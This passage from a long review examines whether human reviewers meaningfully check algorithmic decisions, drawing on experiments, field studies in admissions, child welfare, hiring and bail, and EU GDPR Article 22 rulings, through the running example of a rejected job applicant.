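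Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that had one weight per feature, like the model that scores Applicant A. Some saw the weights, which included $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only the predicted price. Some had a model with two features and others had one with eight, but the researchers chose apartments for which both models almost always predicted the same price.

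In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at guessing its predictions, so they had understood how it worked. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its weights. Following it more closely would have made them more accurate, since the model was better than they were.

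The researchers then showed everyone an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, as much as it would have added for another 700 square feet, which would almost double the apartment's size. It could not account for three bathrooms being of little use with one bedroom. People who could see the weight on bathrooms had the information they needed to spot the problem, yet they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't see the weight. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices produced the same result.

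Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In their fourth experiment, with 800 people, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning made people better at correcting the price, and among those who saw it, seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

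The third experiment points to another remedy. A thousand participants estimated every price themselves before they learned that there was a model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between people who saw the simple model with its weights and people who saw the complex one without them. People who saw the weights were also no worse than others at correcting the price of the unusual apartments. Having to study each apartment first may have made its oddities easier to notice, though the experiment didn't test this explanation directly.

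If recruiters behave like the participants, a recruiter who sees the −0.6 for employment gaps may check the arithmetic and overlook the temporary contract on Applicant A's CV. A note about a job on the CV that the software didn't count would probably help her more. However, pricing apartments is quite different from judging people, and the participants were members of the public who had only just started using the model.

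The weights may be more useful to whoever tests the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their unusual apartments by looking at the weight on bathrooms and working out where it would cause errors. A model owner could likewise use the weight on gaps to look for applicants the model is likely to score wrongly, before the employer uses it to reject anyone.

More recently, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tried graphs instead of weights. They asked 280 people to predict how many bicycles a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour. About half saw graphs of how temperature, time of day and other features affected the model's predictions. Those who saw the graphs had an average error of 108.8 bicycles, against 115.9 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers calculate that they would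 have needed 1,289 participants to detect such a small effect reliably, so the graphs may have helped a little. The graphs also described the model in general, whereas a reviewer deciding a single case would want an explanation of that particular prediction.

How software presents information can also affect people who check a whole model. Law, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias*, asked 16 people to look for bias in models that rated employees. One version of the software showed every measure and highlighted the suspicious ones. Another listed only the suspicious ones, though users could open the rest. Participants often wanted to investigate measures that the software hadn't flagged, but they considered these less when they used the list. The study was small, but its finding is relevant to any employer whose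 dashboard shows only alerts.

### Control over the output and control over the model

People are often reluctant to use a model they know is imperfect, even when it outperforms them. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. According to Bohlen and colleagues, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2018 that people became more willing to use a model when they could slightly adjust its predictions, and that their results improved overall.

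Bohlen and colleagues found the same in their bicycle experiment. Of the participants who had to either accept all the model's predictions unchanged or work without it, 51.1% chose the model. When people could move each prediction by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose it, and the average error fell from 128.3 to 109.5.

Sele and Chugunova found that adjustments made predictions worse, which need not conflict with this result because the two experiments measured different things. In the bicycle experiment, people who chose not to use the model had to predict without seeing its output, and most did worse than the model would have. Letting people make changes persuaded more of them to use the model, which would have reduced the average error even if the changes were useless. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, everyone received a recommendation, so the difference in accuracy came from the changes.

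A third group in the bicycle experiment saw every prediction and could change each one as much as they liked. Their average error was 100, compared with about 80 for the model across the data, so their changes probably made the predictions worse on average. Still, 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, and all but one of those 68 had access to its predictions.

Being able to change a model's recommendations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Sele and Chugunova's participants chose whether to receive recommendations from a model or from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. They chose the model 66% of the time when they couldn't adjust the recommendations, and seven percentage points more often when they could. Those who could adjust also rated their confidence in their predictions higher, at 48 out of 100 compared with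 41, although their predictions were slightly less accurate. Recruiters who can override screening software may therefore like it better and feel surer of their decisions, but this isn't evidence that they are correcting its mistakes.

In a 2023 paper, Cheng and Chouldechova compared outcome control, such as changing a model's output, with process control, which means having a say in how the model is built. Bohlen and colleagues list letting people choose the training algorithm, the method that produces the model, as one of the main ways to reduce aversion to algorithms.

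For Applicant A, this is the difference between overriding her result and changing the weight on gaps. But a finding that process control reduces aversion shows only that people are more willing to use a model they helped to shape. They may not have chosen a better one, and a recruiter who helped to choose a model might be slower to admit its faults. Choosing a training algorithm also gives people limited influence, since it does not change the target, such as managers' appraisals.

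### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when available information shows it to be wrong. Sele and Chugunova tested for it by comparing how people treated nearly identical recommendations from the model and from another person. People were equally likely to change either kind. Their changes averaged around 11 percentiles, but were about 0.9 percentiles smaller when the recommendation came from the model. They also had more confidence in the model, although the researchers had told them it was no more accurate.

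That effect is small and doesn't appear in every experiment. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues told some participants that the predictions came from a human expert, which didn't significantly change how closely they followed them. Much of the apparent deference to machines may be anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards any number one has just seen. Participants who had the model's help overpriced the unusual apartments compared with those who had no model. If anchoring is the main cause, telling recruiters that software is fallible won't help much, but hiding the score until they have formed their own view might.

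Reviewers may also put in less effort when they expect the software to be right. Kaya and Bogers describe an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but did worse than inexperienced ones when they had higher-quality AI. Dell'Acqua calls this drop in effort "falling asleep at the wheel". Employers who improve the software could therefore make their reviewers less useful on the cases it still gets wrong.

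Bohlen and colleagues list several causes of algorithm aversion from earlier research. People expect machines to be perfect and lose patience when they see one make a mistake, they want control for themselves, and they doubt that an algorithm can take someone's particular circumstances into account. This last doubt is sometimes correct. The three-feature model has no information about why Applicant A was out of work, so a recruiter who distrusts it on that point isn't being irrational. Her distrust becomes a problem when she also ignores the model on matters where its predictions are more accurate than hers.

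Sele and Chugunova found no aversion to algorithms, perhaps because their participants never learned how accurate the recommendations were. Recruiters likewise rarely find out when software wrongly rejects someone, so they may trust its rejections too much. But Kaya and Bogers report that Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux found recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI.

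Both problems can occur in the same arrangement. Gaudeul and colleagues found that a discriminatory AI made professionals' choices more discriminatory, while professionals overrode a fair AI to suit their own preferences. Training reviewers to trust software less could reduce the first problem but worsen the second. An employer can't tell which problem it has from the number of overrides, since a reviewer who overrides often may be doing so in the wrong cases.

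### Accuracy, bias and reasons

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public doing a short task for a small payment, and no applicant lost a real job because of their choices. There is little evidence so far that experienced recruiters with more at stake would do better. Wilson and colleagues found that people's hiring experience didn't noticeably affect how they responded to biased advice, though few can have had as much experience as a full-time recruiter. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment didn't prevent discrimination either.

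A more serious limitation is that participants worked alone, using only what was on the screen. A recruiter can ring an applicant, ask a colleague what a job title means, or read a letter explaining an employment gap. The experiments mostly test reviewers as a second method of classifying the same files, the role Creel and Hellman describe, and suggest that people are not very good at it. They don't test whether reviewers make good use of facts the model didn't have, which is the kind of review that would help someone like Applicant A, who was nursing a parent.

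These experiments also mainly measure accuracy or bias. A participant who picks the right candidate for a bad reason scores as well as one who picks him for a good reason. That is fine for an employer that only wants fewer mistakes. But human review restores reason-giving only if the reviewer's stated reasons affected the result, and an accuracy score can't show whether they did.

Wilson and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on this. After the task, they asked participants how good the software's recommendations were and how important they had been to their decisions. People who called the recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to choose mostly White candidates for high-status jobs when the software recommended only non-White ones. Among people who said the recommendations were unimportant, decisions changed by only 4% on average when extreme advice matched racial stereotypes,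 but by 49.3% when it went against them. This analysis was exploratory and needs replication, but if it holds up, it supports the earlier worry that reviewers can be sincerely mistaken about what decided a case.

Gaudeul and colleagues came closest to studying reasons directly. They asked 13 volunteers from their experiment to repeat part of it while thinking aloud, and to reflect on their own biases. The volunteers asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Thinking aloud can reveal which considerations people regard as relevant, but it can't establish that those considerations decided the case. Giving reviewers paired files, as described earlier, could test whether they did. Wilson and colleagues did something similar when they varied the software's advice while keeping the candidates equally qualified.

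## Field studies of reviewers at work

Reviewers at work often have information that the participants in those experiments lacked. Field studies suggest that reviewers often don't follow misleading scores, especially when they have information the model lacks. It is much harder to tell from these studies whether reviewers have good reasons for their decisions.

### Two scores for the same applicant

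Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested whether admissions decisions depend on which of two equally defensible scores officers happen to see. They worked with a highly selective American university that had made test scores optional during the pandemic, as applications were rising. The university wanted a new signal to help its officers divide their attention among 19,545 applications in the 2022 regular round.

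The researchers built two models that used the university's past decisions to predict whether it would admit an applicant. Both models used grades, courses, essays, activities and personal details, but not recommendation letters or SAT results. They differed only in that one was trained on one year of decisions and the other on two. The one-year model scored 86.9 and the two-year model 87.8 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks people, where 50 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect.

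Officers saw a decile from 1 to 10 beside each application, with 10 for the applicants most likely to get in. The two models gave different deciles to 73.2% of applicants. For each application, the researchers chose at random which model's decile to display, and the officers didn't know which model it came from. When the deciles differed, chance decided whether officers saw the higher or the lower one. Deliberately giving some applicants a worse score would have been unethical, but neither model was clearly better.

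Lee and colleagues use this to measure algorithmic sensitivity, which is how much a decision shifts when the reviewer sees a more favourable score for the same person:

algorithmic sensitivity = average of (result with the higher score shown − result with the lower score shown)

The result is 1 if the university admits the applicant and 0 if it doesn't, and the average covers everyone on whom the models disagree. If officers would admit 40% of these applicants when shown the higher score and 30% when shown the lower one, the sensitivity is 10 percentage points. Nobody can observe the same applicant under both conditions, but if the score shown is chosen at random, the difference between the two groups' admission rates is a fair estimate. The measure suits admissions, where there is no agreed right answer, because it doesn't require knowing who deserved a place.

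The models disagreed about 14,305 applicants. Officers admitted about 4.0% of those whose lower score was on display and 4.4% of those whose higher score was. The estimated sensitivity was 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33 (p = 0.21), so the difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, is:

0.42 ± 1.96 × 0.33 = −0.23 to 1.07 percentage points

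Lee and colleagues conclude that their data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. That limit is small compared with the roughly 40-point shift in people's choices that one-sided advice caused in the hiring experiment. But these applicants had only a 4% chance of admission, so an extra 1.07 points would raise that chance by about a quarter. The study shows that the displayed score didn't dominate decisions, but it doesn't rule out an effect that would matter to an applicant near the margin.

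### When the two scores were far apart

Lee and colleagues also say that officers were insensitive to the score even when the models disagreed substantially, because the effects varied in direction across different sizes of disagreement. This claim has less support than the overall result, because the published breakdown seems to contain a sign error. Where the first model's score was three deciles higher, officers admitted 5.3% of applicants when they saw the higher score and 1.6% when they saw the lower one. The paper lists this positive effect as negative, and it reverses the sign for every other size of disagreement in which the first model gave the higher score. The overall estimate has the right sign.

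Recalculating from the published admission rates gives the following picture. It leaves out 55 applicants whose scores differed by more than six deciles.

| Gap between the two scores | Applicants | Admitted, lower score shown | Admitted, higher score shown | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 decile | 6,375 | 5.1% | 4.6% | −0.5 |
| 2 deciles | 3,880 | 3.7% | 4.9% | +1.2 |
| 3 deciles | 2,213 | 1.6% | 4.0% | +2.4 |
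| 4 to 6 deciles | 1,782 | 3.5% | 2.8% | −0.7 |

When the gap was two or three deciles, applicants seem to have done better if officers saw the higher score. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance in a comparison planned in advance, but this one wasn't. The effect also disappears at wider gaps, where any influence of the score should have been strongest, although few applicants fell into that group. Chance therefore remains a plausible explanation. Still, someone with the original data should rerun the breakdown before anyone relies on the claim that large disagreements made no difference.

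The same sign error affects a check on 3,561 applicants whom at least one model placed in the top two deciles. Lee and colleagues report an average effect of −0.5 points for this group. The corrected effect is about +0.5, which is still well within what chance could produce.

### Why the result may not carry over to job screening

A finding of little sensitivity doesn't show how officers used the score. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed decile, but they would have done so even if no officer had looked at the score, because the models predicted officers' decisions from much of the same material that officers read. Lee and colleagues take the rise to show that the scores were "consequential inputs", though they later acknowledge that officers may have given the score little weight or used it while discounting small differences.

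The university also gave the score very little influence over admissions. Officers could use it to decide which applications to read first, or to notice one they might have overlooked, but it never advanced or eliminated anyone. Experienced staff who were used to exercising discretion reviewed every applicant, and they had letters and counsellors' reports that the models lacked.

In much job screening, by contrast, the algorithm rejects applicants before a recruiter sees them. The employer Applicant A applied to rejects everyone with a probability below 0.6. The two equally accurate models described earlier give her 0.52 and 0.68, so the choice of model determines whether she reaches the shortlist. For applicants like her, whose scores fall on either side of the threshold, the algorithmic sensitivity of that stage is 100 percentage points. A recruiter who reads only the shortlist does not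 reduce that sensitivity, even if they are as independent as the admissions officers.

Lee and colleagues varied the score to see whether the officers' decisions followed it. They didn't test whether officers noticed errors or corrected unfairness in the models, and they don't claim that the officers were performing oversight. They warn against treating the result as a general endorsement of having a human in the loop, and cite the researcher Ben Green's 2022 argument that oversight requirements have repeatedly lent legitimacy to flawed systems.

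Reviewers who see an explicit recommendation may be easier to sway. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, studied a large company hiring software engineers. In decisions about similar applicants, the company's screeners agreed with 60% of the algorithm's recommendations to interview someone when they didn't know what it had recommended, and with 85% when they did. Nobody had told them how the algorithm worked or how accurate it was.

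This comparison has two weaknesses. The company interviewed all the applicants in the second group whatever the screeners said, so agreeing with the algorithm had no consequences. Cowgill's draft is also unfinished, and elsewhere it describes the algorithm's role as hidden from recruiting staff. Still, a jump of 25 points makes it hard to assume that professional experience alone keeps reviewers from being swayed by an algorithm's suggestion.

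### Facts that the score left out

Reviewers seem to do best when they can see facts that the model has missed. Some of the clearest evidence comes from a computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, they have had a model's score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will later remove a child from home or receive another report. For a time, faulty database queries left some families' histories out of the model's data, so workers saw the wrong score.

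De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores hotline workers saw with the scores they should have seen. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, workers ordered an investigation for almost 60% of the calls that the fault had scored too low and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case in more than half of the investigations of underscored calls, compared with 15% of the others. The hotline workers appear to have spotted many serious calls despite the score.

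Workers were less successful with families whom the software had scored too high. The pattern was clear only at the top of the scale, where the software labelled cases "mandatory" and workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop a case. They investigated 66% of all cases with this label and 57% of those that had received it in error. That reduction is modest, although some of the wrongly labelled families may have needed a visit anyway.

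De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still hear the call and open the county's records, which showed the missing history. The software made the same kind of error when it missed the temporary contract on Applicant A's CV, and a reviewer can catch such an error if she has the original document and time to read it. The workers had also learned to screen calls before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired afterwards, who have always had a score, would develop the same skill.

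The "correct" score in the study was itself a model's estimate, so workers whose decisions agreed with it weren't necessarily better at judging risk than the model would have been without the fault. But the study does show that they didn't follow the displayed number blindly.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a more recent randomised trial that measured whether children were better off. It covered 4,681 cases in a county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random set of families, the team could consult an algorithm that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. Teams consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions and were free to ignore it.

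Children in the group where teams had access to the algorithm had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though the teams investigated the same share of families in both groups. Surprisingly, access to the algorithm didn't lead the teams to investigate more of the families with high scores. The model predicted how much danger a child was in, and Grimon and Mills suggest that the workers also considered whether an investigation would help. A family with a long record and a high score might already have had every kind of visit the county could offer.

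The algorithm's score came from past child-welfare records that the workers could already read. The model did not use the new allegation or whatever else the team knew about the family's present situation. Summarising the history in one number may have left workers more time to think about what had changed. The benefits were greatest in complicated cases, including those where workers had said they were unsure.

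Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better with the algorithm than the algorithm would have done alone. They calculated this from the data because letting the algorithm decide was neither legal nor practical. Their study belongs to a research programme led partly by the tool's developer, so independent replication is especially desirable. According to Grimon and Mills, a similar trial elsewhere, described by Fitzpatrick and colleagues in a 2022 paper, lacked the statistical power to detect effects on children, partly because of the pandemic.

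Human knowledge may also matter in less dramatic settings. Lee and colleagues describe a 2025 trial by Schechtman and colleagues at Georgia State University, where advisers used an algorithm to decide which students needed help. Schechtman's team estimated that the advisers had plausibly relied on facts outside the algorithm for about two-thirds of their interventions.

When the reviewer and the model have the same facts, the case for human judgement looks much weaker. In Cowgill's study, the algorithm processed everything the screeners could see on a résumé, although the screeners could also look up an unfamiliar college. The company arranged interviews at random for some applicants whom the algorithm favoured, including people whom screeners would have rejected. Of these, 37% passed, and they were 14% more likely to pass than the applicants whom both the screeners and the algorithm had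 chosen. The interviewers didn't know who had picked each applicant. Once Cowgill took account of the algorithm's ranking, the screeners' ratings added nothing to predictions of who would pass.

Cowgill contrasts his algorithm with the job tests that Hoffman, Kahn and Li examined in 2016, which used a formula to weight applicants' answers to multiple-choice questions. A manager who overrides such a test disregards information that isn't on the résumé. She therefore needs either information that is in neither the résumé nor the test, or a reason to think the test measures the wrong thing.

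### Whether discretion narrows gaps between groups

Defenders of human review often say that it reduces an algorithm's bias. The best-known evidence for this also comes from Allegheny County. In 2022, Cheng and colleagues calculated that investigating every family the tool gave a high score would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between Black and white children. The decisions of workers who used the tool produced a gap of 9 points.

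After the county supplied corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the work and found gaps of 17.9 and 7.1 points (*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*).

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
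| Tool alone (calculated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

Stapleton and colleagues say that workers reduced the algorithm's disparities, which is true compared with a policy the county never adopted. The gap that families actually experienced hardly changed, falling from 7.8 points to 7.1. It would be more accurate to say that workers stopped the tool from making the gap much worse.

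The corrected data also reversed a finding about accuracy. In the original analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than the workers who used it (51.0% against 46.5%). In the new analysis, it was slightly less accurate (48.4% against 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer think either can be called more accurate. They add that it is unfair to measure workers against the tool's target, because they weren't trying to predict the same outcomes.

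Kaya and Bogers compared the candidates suggested by the software at Jobindex, the Danish job portal, with those recruiters chose to contact. They divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the corresponding share of men. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment by this measure, and 0.8 means that a woman's CV was 20% less likely than a man's to lead to contact. For each job, they took only as many of the software's top suggestions as there were people the recruiter contacted, so that the two groups were the same size.

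| Candidates | Ratio of women to men |
|---|---|
| Software's top suggestions, all 58,765 jobs | 0.70 |
| Contacted, recruiter skipped the suggestions (21,695 jobs) | 0.81 |
| Contacted, recruiter checked the suggestions (37,070 jobs) | 0.85 |
| – of whom, chosen from the suggestions | 0.79 |
| – of whom, found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and software together produced the fairest lists, and that looking at the software's suggestions improved later searches. Judging by the figures, recruiters' choices do seem more balanced than the software's. The evidence that combining the two helped is weaker, because nobody assigned jobs at random. Recruiters decided when to check the suggestions, often based on the job's industry or how difficult it seemed.

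The types of job may explain much of the difference. The software's top suggestions had a ratio of 0.71 in the jobs where recruiters checked them and 0.70 across all jobs, so the ratio must have been about 0.68 in the jobs where recruiters skipped them. On these rough figures, checking the suggestions made almost no difference, since recruiters improved on the software's ratio by about 0.14 when they checked and about 0.13 when they didn't.

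The ratio also compares recruiters' choices with all available CVs, most of which are irrelevant to any one vacancy. A portal with many vacancies for electricians would have a low ratio even if every recruiter treated women and men alike. Kaya (who works for Jobindex) and Bogers accept that the comparison needs better measures of who is suitable for each job.

It isn't clear how the recruiters achieved more balanced lists. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender in its search results, and the researchers had to infer many candidates' gender from their first names. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, perhaps without realising it. Recruiters did favour women for executive posts (1.39) and men for childcare jobs (0.73), the less common gender in each field. But they favoured the more common gender for medical secretaries (2.43) and mechanics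 (0.62), so a wish to balance the lists can't be the whole explanation.

Discretion has widened racial gaps elsewhere. In 2019, Alex Albright studied a Kentucky reform that introduced a default bail recommendation based on a defendant's risk score. According to Lee and colleagues, she found that judges were more likely to replace the default with harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention another cause from Albright's study, which is that judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often. White defendants therefore benefited more from the reform, even though the recommendations didn't favour them in this way.

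Lee and colleagues report that Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied judges in Virginia and found that higher risk scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but that judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores. Many people would find that leniency defensible, because a young person may be more likely to reoffend and still be less to blame. The judges also used the scores less over time, and the reform didn't bring the improvement in public safety its designers had expected. In a separate trial by Imai and colleagues (2023), giving a judge a risk assessment had little effect on decisions, though Grimon and Mills point out that only one judge took part.

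Reviewers' independence doesn't have a consistent effect on fairness. In Kentucky, judges' departures from the default hurt Black defendants, while in Allegheny County, departures from the tool kept a racial gap from growing. An employer therefore can't tell from how often reviewers override software whether the overrides will make its decisions more or less fair.

### Knowledge, time and the cost of disagreeing

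These results fit together better if one looks at what reviewers knew and what happened to them when they disagreed with the software.

| Reviewers | What they had that the model lacked | What disagreeing required |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions officers (Lee and colleagues) | Letters, counsellors' reports, the university's priorities | Nothing, as the score made no recommendation |
| Company screeners (Cowgill) | Little beyond the same résumé | Saying so, with no effect on the interview |
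| Hotline workers (De-Arteaga and colleagues) | The call and the correct records | A supervisor's approval to drop the highest scores |
| Child-protection teams (Grimon and Mills) | The new allegation, other records, colleagues | Nothing, as consulting the score was optional |
| Danish recruiters (Kaya and Bogers) | Their own search of the database | Nothing, as they could skip the list |

In most of these workplaces, the software gave people information and left the decision to them. A recruiter is in a different position if she can confirm a rejection with a click but must justify every override to her manager. Even so, needing approval doesn't always stop people from overriding the software. Hotline workers and their supervisors dropped about a third of the cases that the software had labelled mandatory.

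Extra information helps only if reviewers have time to read it. Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time on each job during busy periods, and the balance of men and women varied a lot from month to month. Kaya and Bogers think workload may be the cause, but they didn't measure how long recruiters spent on each job. The share of women also rose at each stage that required closer attention. When recruiters searched without the software's suggestions, the ratio was 0.69 among the CVs they saw or opened and 0.81 among the people they contacted. This could mean that closer reading is fairer, or just that recruiters apply different criteria for the final choice.

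Child-protection teams also have only minutes for each family, but one person looks up records while another takes notes, and the group discusses what to do. Grimon and Mills found that the algorithm reduced inequality more when larger teams used it. A recruiter reviewing 850 rejections alone has no colleague to catch mistakes such as a misread date.

A wrong decision rarely harms the reviewer and the person she is judging equally. A hotline worker who dismisses a report may have to answer for it if the child is later badly hurt, but an unnecessary investigation mostly harms the family. This may be one reason workers in Allegheny County were better at overriding scores that were too low than scores that were too high, although De-Arteaga and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Judges deciding bail face a similar imbalance, because people will hear about a released defendant who commits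 a crime, but seldom about a detained one who would not have.

In hiring, this imbalance works against Applicant A. If the recruiter overrides the software to advance her and she performs badly, the employer can see the mistake and who made it, but nobody finds out if the recruiter confirms the rejection of someone who would have been excellent. Recruiters are therefore likely to be more willing to reject people the software recommends than to advance people it rejects, unless their employer deliberately makes it easy to advance them. Cowgill's company came closer to doing so than most. It had no fixed number of posts to fill and made an offer to anyone who passed its interviews, so advancing a doubtful applicant took only the interviewers' time.

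### An independent decision can still lack reasons

Low algorithmic sensitivity shows that one arbitrary influence, the choice of model, had little effect on decisions, but not that something better replaced it. An admissions officer who tossed a coin for every file would have a sensitivity of zero, as would one who rejected everyone from a town she disliked. Their decisions would be independent of the score, but neither officer would have an adequate reason for any of them.

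The Kentucky judges are a real example of this problem. Each time they imposed harsher conditions than the default, they were using their own judgement, and they could probably have justified the decision by pointing to something about the case. Only the pattern across many cases showed that they treated Black defendants worse than comparable white ones. If race influenced the judges, those justifications would not fully explain their decisions.

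A reviewer can also give a relevant reason that turns out to be wrong. In Cowgill's study, when screeners rejected people whom the algorithm favoured, the reason they gave most often was a lack of qualifications. More than a third of these people later passed interviews with the company's engineers. This doesn't show that the screeners were insincere. Lack of qualifications is a proper reason for rejecting someone, and an applicant could answer it by pointing to her experience. But none of the applicants had the chance, and the company learned of the mistakes only because it interviewed some of them at random.

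Outcome data can still reveal a lot about reviewers as a group. When workers investigated families whose displayed scores were too low more often than other families with the same displayed scores, they must have been responding to something besides the score. When judges treat comparable defendants differently by race, any innocent explanation is doubtful. If people whom the software rejected but reviewers advanced do as well as those whom the software advanced, the reviewers are probably using some useful information.

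Outcome data can't identify the consideration that decided a particular case. Suppose two recruiters each reverse the same ten rejections, and eight of the ten people go on to earn good appraisals. One recruiter called each applicant to ask about a gap in their employment, while the other advanced everyone who had gone to the recruiter's own school. Their records are identical, although only the first recruiter could give an applicant a good reason for the decision. The records would differ only in a case where the two considerations led to different decisions.

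Employers also lack outcome data that doctors and social workers can sometimes get. Grimon and Mills used hospital records, which cover both the children the teams investigated and those they decided not to. No comparable record shows how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

Researchers can get closer to the reasons for a decision by studying records made at the time. The child-protection teams took notes as they talked, and Grimon and Mills used software to compare the notes from cases with and without the algorithm. Access to the score seems to have led teams to talk more about family structure and about how a family's circumstances had changed in light of its history. Because the researchers had assigned access at random, they can fairly attribute the change to the algorithm. The notes are better evidence than answers people give afterwards, but, as with thinking aloud,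 they can't establish that what the teams discussed decided the case.

Lee and colleagues describe fieldwork in a large police department and a criminal court, published by Brayne and Christin in 2021, which found that people's discretion tended to shift to less visible parts of the work when such organisations adopted predictive tools. In recruiting, this could mean that every override is logged but the most important choices are made earlier and go unrecorded, when somebody decides which search to run or which list to skip.

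Even careful, well-documented decisions may exclude the people they affect. The families in Grimon and Mills's trial took no part in the morning meetings, and those the teams decided not to investigate often never learned that anyone had reported them. The teams may have weighed sensible considerations and protected more children as a result, but a parent who could have corrected the history on the screen had no chance to do so before the team decided whether to investigate.

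## Laws, court rulings and documented cases

Lawmakers in several countries have tried to guarantee people a chance to respond, which those parents didn't get. Most of their rules require an organisation to involve a person in the decision, or reward it for doing so. How much such a rule helps Applicant A depends on whether the reviewer has the authority to change the result and can find out how the model reached it, and whether the applicant gets reasons she can dispute. Few rules provide all three, and several let an organisation withhold reasons once a person is involved.

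### Europe's rule on fully automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An employer that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

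If Applicant A had applied for a job in the EU and nobody had opened her file, her rejection would fall under this rule. The employer would probably argue that automation was necessary. In 2018 guidance, Europe's data protection authorities accepted that automation may be necessary if tens of thousands of people apply and the employer needs a shortlist. The argument is much weaker for 1,000 applications, which one recruiter could read in about two weeks.

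Article 22 doesn't define how much human involvement exempts a decision from the rule. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) quotes the same guidance, which requires oversight to be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The guidance doesn't require the reviewer to see the model's weights.

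The EU may soon change Article 22. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the European Commission proposed a package of amendments in November 2025. The package would have rewritten the article to say when organisations may automate decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to automated decisions. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that this would abandon a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) then welcomed signs that national governments had dropped the change.

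That may have been too optimistic. A May 2026 draft from the Council of the EU, where those governments negotiate, restores the wording about a right. But its explanatory text still says an employer may automate a decision even if a person could have made it. If the final law keeps that sentence, Applicant A could no longer object that a recruiter had time to read her file.

The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* explains that negotiations can't start until the European Parliament also adopts a position. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies, and the May draft may differ from the agreed position.

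### When the score is the decision

An organisation can try to avoid Article 22 by having one company produce the score and another make the decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated such scores, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

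The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The judges also pointed out that a narrower reading would leave a gap in the law, because only the bank would owe the woman an explanation, and it wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

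The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that scores job applicants. If employers draw strongly on its scores, the vendor wouldn't be exempt just because a recruiter clicks "confirm" afterwards. The Court hasn't ruled on this. The argument about a gap is weaker when an employer runs its own model, because the employer then holds all the information.

The court also didn't specify how much a decision must depend on a score to draw "strongly" on it. Algorithmic sensitivity could provide evidence. The admissions officers barely responded to a more favourable score, so it would be hard to argue that they drew strongly on it. Applicant A's employer, by contrast, rejects everyone who scores below 0.6.

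### What an organisation must explain

The GDPR entitles people subject to fully automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice considered what this means in case C-203/22, in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, had used an automated assessment to rate her as not creditworthy enough.

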